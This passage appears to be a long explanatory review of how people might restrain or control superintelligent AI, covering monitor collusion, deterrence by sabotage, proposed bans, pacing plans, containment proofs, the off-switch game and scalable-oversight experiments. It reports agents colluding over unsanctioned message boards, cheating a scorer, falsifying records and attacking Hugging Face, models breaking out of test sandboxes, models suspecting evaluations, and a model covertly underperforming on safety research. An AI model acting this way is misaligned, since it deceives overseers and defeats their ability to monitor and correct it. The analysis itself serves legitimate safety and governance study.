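A balance among AI systems protects people only if the systems do not collude against them. Drexler considered such collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. Suppose ten AI monitors watch another system, and each has a 30% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they are copies of one model that reason alike, the chance is 70%, the same as with one monitor. Developers would therefore need monitors with different training, different information and a reward for exposing one another.

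OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a bad sign for the idea that AI systems would restrain one another. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The other 500 or so did not prevent it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the models acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The incident is strong evidence that similar agents can cooperate against instructions, but much weaker evidence that systems from rival companies would, because all the agents came from one company and were working in one evaluation.

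Rivalry between the systems might not help people much either. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another in the late eighteenth century, and they kept the balance of power between them by dividing Poland. Powerful AI systems with different goals could likewise agree to a settlement that harmed people if they judged it less damaging to themselves than a fight. People would be safer if some of the systems aimed to protect them.

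### Barak's proposal to keep aligned AI ahead

Boaz Barak proposed a plan of this kind in November 2026. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and aligned systems under human direction would stay ahead of misaligned ones. That lead would keep any misaligned system from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. The plan allows for the possibility that someone builds a misaligned AI, so it could work after a superintelligence exists as well as before.

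Defenders need a lasting lead over misaligned systems. If those systems are a year behind, defenders have a year to find and repair the weaknesses that the systems will later be able to exploit, which is not enough if the repairs take 18 months. Caution also makes the lead harder to keep. A developer that spends a fifth of its computing power on safety needs 25% more in total than a rival that spends none to do the same amount of other work.

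The monitors must also be trustworthy. In a March 2026 post on Windows on Theory, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak wrote that people could no longer supervise AI reliably and at scale by themselves. He thought models could take over much of the supervision because they showed no very significant scheming or collusion, and he called this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety. He also warned that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. The Hugging Face attack four months later weakened his case for relying on models as supervisors.

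Defense also must not require many more resources than attack. Suppose misaligned AI runs on 2% of the world's AI chips and aligned AI on the other 98%, which is 49 times as many. The defenders can manage if stopping an attack takes ten times as much computing power as making one, but not if it takes 100 times as much. They also have to succeed nearly every time. If they stop 99.9% of attacks and face 1,000 independent attempts, they have a 37% chance of stopping them all.

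The balance probably varies by field. A company can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every customer within days. A vaccine against an artificial disease would take much longer to make and distribute, no matter how much smarter the defenders were. One critic, commenting on Barak's 2025 essay *Six thoughts on AI safety*, wrote that the case for humanity surviving a misaligned superintelligence was "missing a lot".

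Barak does not think the present course will meet these conditions, and he expects people to lose control quickly if it continues. Mowshowitz objects that even the better course needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one. This gap is serious because a misaligned system might otherwise improve faster than the defenses. Barak's plan therefore depends more on government action than it first appears to.

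### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also restrain one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence. If the attempt succeeded, the rival might dominate everyone else, and if it failed, the AI might escape everyone's control. Other states could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb the data centers as a last resort.

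Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists because data centers are vulnerable to attack. To make it more stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities and accept some inspection.

The idea is easier to judge as a game between two states, A and B. Each either races to build a superintelligence or holds back. The payoffs below are invented, and A's is listed first. The last column assumes that a state that holds back tries to sabotage a rival that races, and succeeds three times in four. If the sabotage succeeds, the racing state gets 1 and the saboteur gets 2, and if it fails, they get 5 and 0.

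| Choices | Without sabotage | With sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 5, 0 | 2, 1.5 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 5 | 1.5, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without sabotage, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. Sabotage makes holding back the better choice for each state, whatever the other does, so they need neither a treaty nor trust.

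The result depends on how often sabotage succeeds. A state that races gets 5 − 4q on average, where q is the chance that the rival stops it. Holding back, which gets it 3, is better only if q is above 50%. If the rival has a 60% chance of detecting the project in time and an 80% chance of stopping a project that it detects, q is 48%, and racing is again the better choice.

Detection may be the plan's weakest part. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are poor guides to how advanced a project is. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with a strong model built on comparatively modest hardware. A state can also mistake an ordinary project for an advanced one and attack it. If it does that often, its rival gains little by holding back.

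The states also have to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI that takes over AI research and improves itself with little human involvement. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the point at which this begins is hard to recognize and may come too late. For example, it is unclear whether a rival state should treat the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as reaching that point, since people still directed the research.

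The risk of escalation also limits the threat of sabotage. In the table, a state whose rival races gets 0 if it does nothing and 1.5 on average if it tries sabotage. But if sabotage could start a war worth −20 to each side, doing nothing is better once the chance of war exceeds about 7%, and the rival may not believe the threat. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, raised the danger of escalation in 2025. An attack on an American or Chinese data center would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

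Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that AI companies are easy to spy on, that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines, and that states can disrupt a project by means well short of bombing. They also thought the alternatives were worse. The point about spying is convincing for the companies as they are now, but a government that took MAIM seriously would start hiding and protecting its projects.

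Sabotage works, at best, only before a superintelligence exists. Afterwards, the system might have copies elsewhere and could help its owners defend themselves. Deterrence also does nothing about a state that does not realize how dangerous its own project has become.

### An international agency, a statement and a bill

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies deployed and secured their systems. Smaller projects would need no license. Major developers might also agree to limit how much AI could improve each year.

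No such agency exists. Inspectors would have some of the advantages they have with nuclear material, since large clusters of chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and better software keeps reducing the number of chips a project needs. An agency would be most useful before a superintelligence exists, though it could still help afterwards by looking for others.

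OpenAI thought it would be too risky and difficult to stop the development of superintelligence. Because the benefits were enormous, the cost fell every year and more groups were joining in, it thought a halt would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement has no legal force and does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. Scientists might also find it hard to agree that superintelligence was safe without studying systems close to it.

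In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a ban with penalties. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, set out these terms:

- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Advanced AI development stops until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.
- A new cabinet-level agency monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence.
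- Companies that break the rules face the "corporate death penalty", and people face up to 20 years in prison.
- The United States seeks international agreements and uses export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The bill's definition is much broader than Bostrom's. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Many people would describe the first kind of system as AGI. Depending on how a court read "broad range", the permanent ban might even apply to models already on sale.

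On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders' office said that legislation to ban artificial superintelligence was "forthcoming" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios noted that the full text had not been released and that support for the legislation was unclear. The legislation has not become law. Common Dreams reported that in late November Sanders urged the incoming Democratic majority to pass a ban, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress could not wait until 2027.

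A ban of this kind works almost entirely before a superintelligence exists. Its clause on destroying one depends on people still being able to do so.

### The appeals at the United Nations

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) lists the main events concerning AI when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

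Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The declaration expresses a goal, but without the United States it cannot bind the companies with the strongest models. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted countries to use their existing power to exclude from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements. That could affect American companies without Washington's consent, although a company might accept losing some customers if it expected to build a superintelligence first. Aguirre also asked for licenses, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

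### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

The most detailed proposal from inside the industry appeared shortly before the UN meeting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons, the growing part AI played in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

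1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, its models and how it trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

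Amodei did not propose halting training. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If those abilities are a year away at the current pace, gaining one extra year would mean halving the pace, and gaining two would mean cutting it to a third.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk also supported the plan, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would do little about a system that escaped during testing, as happened in July.

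In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be made safe. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In principle such a limit could hold indefinitely, whereas a speed limit only delays a given level of ability. But it would require measuring the gap between AI and people, and no accepted measure exists.

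Some critics doubt that companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws others into a race for superintelligence. Karpf's point is a good reason to want evaluators and rules that Anthropic does not control, which Amodei also asks for, but it does not show that a slower pace would not help.

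### Why governments and Nvidia resist

The United States has so far chosen voluntary measures. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, a company team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord does not limit how capable models may become or how fast they may improve.

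Trump's main argument is the race with China. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there will probably be no second place. In November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", and that the newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

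They had some grounds for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. If American companies were 12 months ahead and slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would disappear after two years. Export controls could make it last longer, but they also make China less likely to agree to the third step.

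Nvidia has argued against both parts of this approach. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the White House accord, but in 2025 he called American export controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors. He also accused Amodei of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and said that open development was safer. In January 2026 he added that alarming talk discourages the investment that would make AI safer. Nvidia would lose sales under a slowdown or tighter controls, and Anthropic might gain from rules that suited it, but these interests don't show which company is right.

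Trump's reasoning matches the table's no-sabotage column, in which racing is always better. It assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. Suppose instead that a state racing alone might lose control, an outcome worth −10 to both sides. If its rival holds back, racing is worse than holding back too once the chance of losing control exceeds about 13%. Each state would then want to hold back if it could be sure the other would too, and inspections could assure it of that. A government that puts the chance at 2% lacks this reason to hold back, so much of the disagreement about treaties is about how likely people are to lose control.

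In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, before governments agree, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply when it matters. The United States and China have at least begun to set up one of the necessary channels, a hotline on which they would report AI incidents to each other. Amodei's November essay welcomes the White House's steps to create it.

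## Whether humans could confine, switch off or supervise a superintelligence, 2021–2026

If neither rivals nor governments prevent a superintelligence, the people who run it will have to control it themselves. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the theory of computation to argue that complete containment is impossible. They define containment as a procedure that stops a program whenever running it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The proof is correct, but many press reports greatly overstated it by taking it to mean that nobody could ever make an advanced AI safe.

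### The proof from the halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one test that always correctly predicts whether a program will finish, for any program and any input. Such a test could, for example, settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A programmer could write a program that searches for an exception and stops only if it finds one. Predicting whether this program stops would show whether the conjecture is true.

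Turing proved in 1936 that no test can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a test existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The program would run forever if the test predicted that it would stop, and stop if the test predicted that it would run forever, so the test would be wrong about this program.

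Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from halting to harm:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm test, which always determines in a finite time whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation so that T itself can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm only if T halts, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
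5. Apply the harm test to the new program, without running it. The result reveals whether T halts.
6. This works for every T and I, so the harm test would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect harm test exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can do this too, so the theorem is not specific to intelligent machines. They acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which is a reasonable worry but not part of the proof.

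### What the proof leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the proof rules out a test that works on every program, while engineers need to check particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easy to check, and they could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

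Alfonseca and colleagues answer that methods for proving software correct work only for very restricted programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. They compare the task to finding "busy beavers", the simple programs that write the most symbols before they halt. No general method can identify them, and in 2021 nobody had settled the question even for machines with five internal states. A group of mostly amateur researchers settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve a particular case of an unsolvable general problem, but this one took more than 60 years, even though the machines were tiny.

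A limit on running time also avoids the halting problem, because it guarantees that the program will stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that one pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation. Developers could in principle test the network on every possible input, but this is impractical because even a 300-bit input, about 37 characters of text, has 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

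Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that always stops, but an agent runs a model in a loop, which can bring the halting problem back unless the loop also has a limit. A judge that checks actions one at a time may also miss harm they do together. The greatest difficulty is writing the judge. It can check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write an equally exact rule for "does not harm people".

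The theorem also permits a test that wrongly rejects some safe programs. Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs, of which 900 are safe. A strict test might approve 200 safe programs and reject the other 800. It would let nothing harmful through, but it would also reject 700 safe programs. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate tests are possible but say they always leave some small rate of error. That is true, but all the errors can be rejections of safe programs, which reduce usefulness, not safety.

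If a system rewrites itself, a safety certificate covers only the version that someone checked. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no general method can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Using a second AI as a supervisor does not help, because any AI able to check a general system is itself a general system that needs checking. He concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

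This result also concerns arbitrary changes. Developers could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita considers this possible but sees it as a sacrifice of generality. The disagreement is therefore about how much ability people would have to give up for a guarantee of safety, and none of these theorems measures that. If the amount is large, a company that insists on proofs will fall behind one that does not.

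### Isolation and its cost

If a machine is confined so that it cannot affect anything, people do not have to predict what it will do. Bostrom called such confinement "boxing" and listed it among ways to limit what an AI can do, along with others such as running it on inferior hardware or installing tripwires that shut it down. But a completely sealed machine is useless, and any answer that people act on gives it some influence over them, as when Vinge's imagined prisoner escapes by giving helpful advice.

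The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested limiting a superintelligence to yes-or-no answers. This would give it far fewer opportunities to persuade people, but 20 such answers are enough to pick one option out of about a million. If chemists used them to decide which of a million compounds to manufacture, the machine would in effect make the choice. The chemists would still be safer than if it could write to them freely, because they would choose the questions and could test the compound.

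### Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control advanced AI

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control a superintelligence by any method, including giving it good goals, which is a broader claim than Alfonseca and colleagues make. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also notes that computer scientists usually check whether a problem has a solution before they invest in solving it, and says nobody has done this for control.

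He argues that control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to one. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being asked, because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise. At each step, the passenger loses authority and the car gets better at avoiding the passenger's mistakes.

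Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Yudkowsky, who is himself pessimistic about AI. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he aims for a proof, but the mathematical results available to him concern arbitrary programs, so they have the same gap as the containment proof. His wider case is a collection of serious difficulties, which are better grounds for pessimism than for a claim of impossibility.

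He also sets an unusually strict standard, counting anything short of 100% safety as inadequate where human survival is at stake, while regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors accept small, measured risks. He has a point about scale. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous error in each decision and makes a million independent decisions a day, the chance of disaster on the first day is 63%. But other safeguards can prevent an error from becoming a disaster, and people can add more of them for the most dangerous decisions.

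### When a machine would leave its off switch alone

An off switch would make many of these guarantees less necessary, provided that the machine did not disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a machine considering an action can take it without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or presses the switch. The machine aims only to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action would be good for them.

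Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who knows which case is true: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the person is best because they block the action when it would do harm. The machine therefore has an incentive to leave the switch working, even though nobody has programmed it to obey. It learns about its own goal from the person's decision.

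The machine's incentive to defer weakens as it becomes more certain, and weakens faster if the person makes mistakes. In the table, the payoffs stay the same while the machine's confidence that the action is good changes. The last column shows how often the person can choose wrongly, in either direction, before deferring stops being the best option.

| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Gain over the best alternative | Highest tolerable error rate |
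|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A machine with a less reliable supervisor would switch itself off in the first row and act without permission in the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is confident about where it should go and the toddler understands little about driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

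A superintelligence might see adults similarly. It would be surer than present machines about the effects of its actions, and people would misjudge its proposals more often. However, the game requires uncertainty about what people want, and a machine could know almost everything about chemistry while remaining unsure about that. But it could also learn about people's wishes from books or conversations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in this case it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

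Designers cannot simply make the machine very unsure of what a person wants, because that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) again finds that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person is irrational.

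The game also assumes that the machine's goal is to serve the person, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. If the machine instead gains 10 from the action regardless of how it affects the person, and the person would block the action 40% of the time, then waiting for the person's decision is worth 6 on average and acting at once is worth 10. The machine therefore has a reason to disable the switch. An earlier proposal, to make a machine indifferent to being switched off, removes its reason to resist but also any reason to keep the switch working.

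### Supervision by weaker judges

People can also supervise a system by judging its work, but someone who could not have done the work may be unable to tell whether it is good. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker supervisors, human or AI, judge stronger systems. An early experiment at OpenAI, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence. The large model learned from examples that the small model had labeled, often wrongly.

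Burns and colleagues measured how much of the large model's ability survived:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it is trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 75%. With a method that reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than its supervisor but well below its ceiling. The student also had no incentive to mislead its supervisor, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might.

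Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did include opponents with such a reason. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores and fitted lines showing how skill at each role rises with general ability. They then used the lines to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would score about 9%.

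| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. All the rates fall further as the gap grows.

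These estimates already assume that the Guard uses the best number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and every step has to succeed. If the game favors neither side, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point steps lowers the overall success rate to about 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time. If the Guard's task is easier, giving it a 600-point advantage over an equally intelligent Houdini, one step across the same gap succeeds 76% of the time, and splitting it in two raises the overall rate to 83%. A chain of supervisors therefore helps only if detecting a problem is easier than hiding it.

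Engels and colleagues found that this varied by game. In Mafia, extra ability helped the detectors more than the deceiver. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attackers more, mainly because their programs were more likely to work, not because they hid the harmful part better. The models were playing roles assigned by their instructions, in much simpler settings than a company's computers, and no humans acted as Guards. The percentages are less useful as forecasts for a superintelligence than as evidence that some kinds of supervision scale better than others.

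A modest failure rate becomes serious when companies keep releasing stronger models. If each new model brings a chance p of permanently losing control, and a new one arrives every τ (tau) months, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one-half is:

half-life = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

With a new model every three months, a 1% risk each time gives a half-life of about 17 years, and a 10% risk gives about 20 months. Releasing models half as often would double both figures.

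### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face tested confinement and supervision. OpenAI had given its agents hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within hours. They then worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept the results. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and kept coordinating after they had the answers.

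Agents also deliberately falsified records, which appeared in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The examples the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the agents were usually trying to fool the scorer, seldom to deceive people. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. These findings show that agents can defeat confinement for something as trivial as a test score, although a system bent on taking over would behave differently.

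OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the activity, and barred its researchers from using it. So people could switch the model off once they knew they needed to. But Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. It took people weeks to understand what was happening, and Wiener had worried that they would understand a machine too late.

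Finding out what had happened was also difficult. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page account by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the outside groups to the events of July 7–13, although METR (2026) acknowledges that the company supplied more data when the first set proved incomplete. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits because they needed AI to read so many transcripts.

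The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong objected to this, and to the investigators' inability to run the main model. These readers pointed to a case in which one AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators found no evidence that either had done this intentionally. But an AI supervisor can be unreliable without conspiring with the system it supervises, and may be so just because it judges things in the same way.

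### Models that expect tests

Companies also try to establish before an incident whether their models are safe. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report treats misalignment separately from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons.

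METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

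Tests become less informative when a model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't affect the results if the model behaves the same way regardless. But if a model that suspected a test equally often misbehaved in 10% of the cases in which it suspected nothing, and never otherwise, testers would see misbehavior in 0.4% of cases. The rate in ordinary use could be up to 25 times as high.

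The same doubt applies to good results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement in behavior, but Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its real-world conduct harder to predict.

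*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

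The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. A laboratory that relied on AI to research how to control later AI systems might lose more than a third of its safety output in this way and attribute the loss to the difficulty of the problems.

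### From present models to a superintelligence

People can still control current models in the most basic sense, because companies own the chips and can stop the programs. The failures of 2026 were mostly failures to notice or correctly judge what models were doing. Better monitoring, wider access for outside investigators, and supervisor models from a different family than the models they oversee could reduce such failures, and none of these requires a scientific breakthrough.

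Controlling present models successfully would be weak evidence that humans could control a superintelligence. The reassurance METR found most convincing, that present models cannot yet do catastrophic harm, would not apply to a superintelligence. A system that plans better than its testers might pass every test for reasons they do not understand. OpenAI was able to shut down its model in July and study what had gone wrong, but a superintelligence that escaped might already have copies elsewhere or human allies who opposed a shutdown, so its makers might not get a second attempt.

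The failures of present models do not prove that supervision will fail, since some of those failures came from test environments that companies could have built better. In mathematics, a weak supervisor can work. The kernel that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can reject an invalid proof from a far more capable system, because every step has to follow exact rules and people agree on what the theorem means. A superintelligence could perhaps write similar proofs about its own software, but its supervisors would first have to specify, in terms that a program can check, what those proofs must guarantee.

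## Whether humans could be displaced without a conflict, 2023–2026

People could lose influence even to AI systems that obey their operators, if companies and governments kept choosing AI over people because it did the work better or more cheaply. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition would push companies and governments to make that choice. Off switches and supervisors guard against a different risk, that a system acts against its operators.

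### Selection among firms and AI systems

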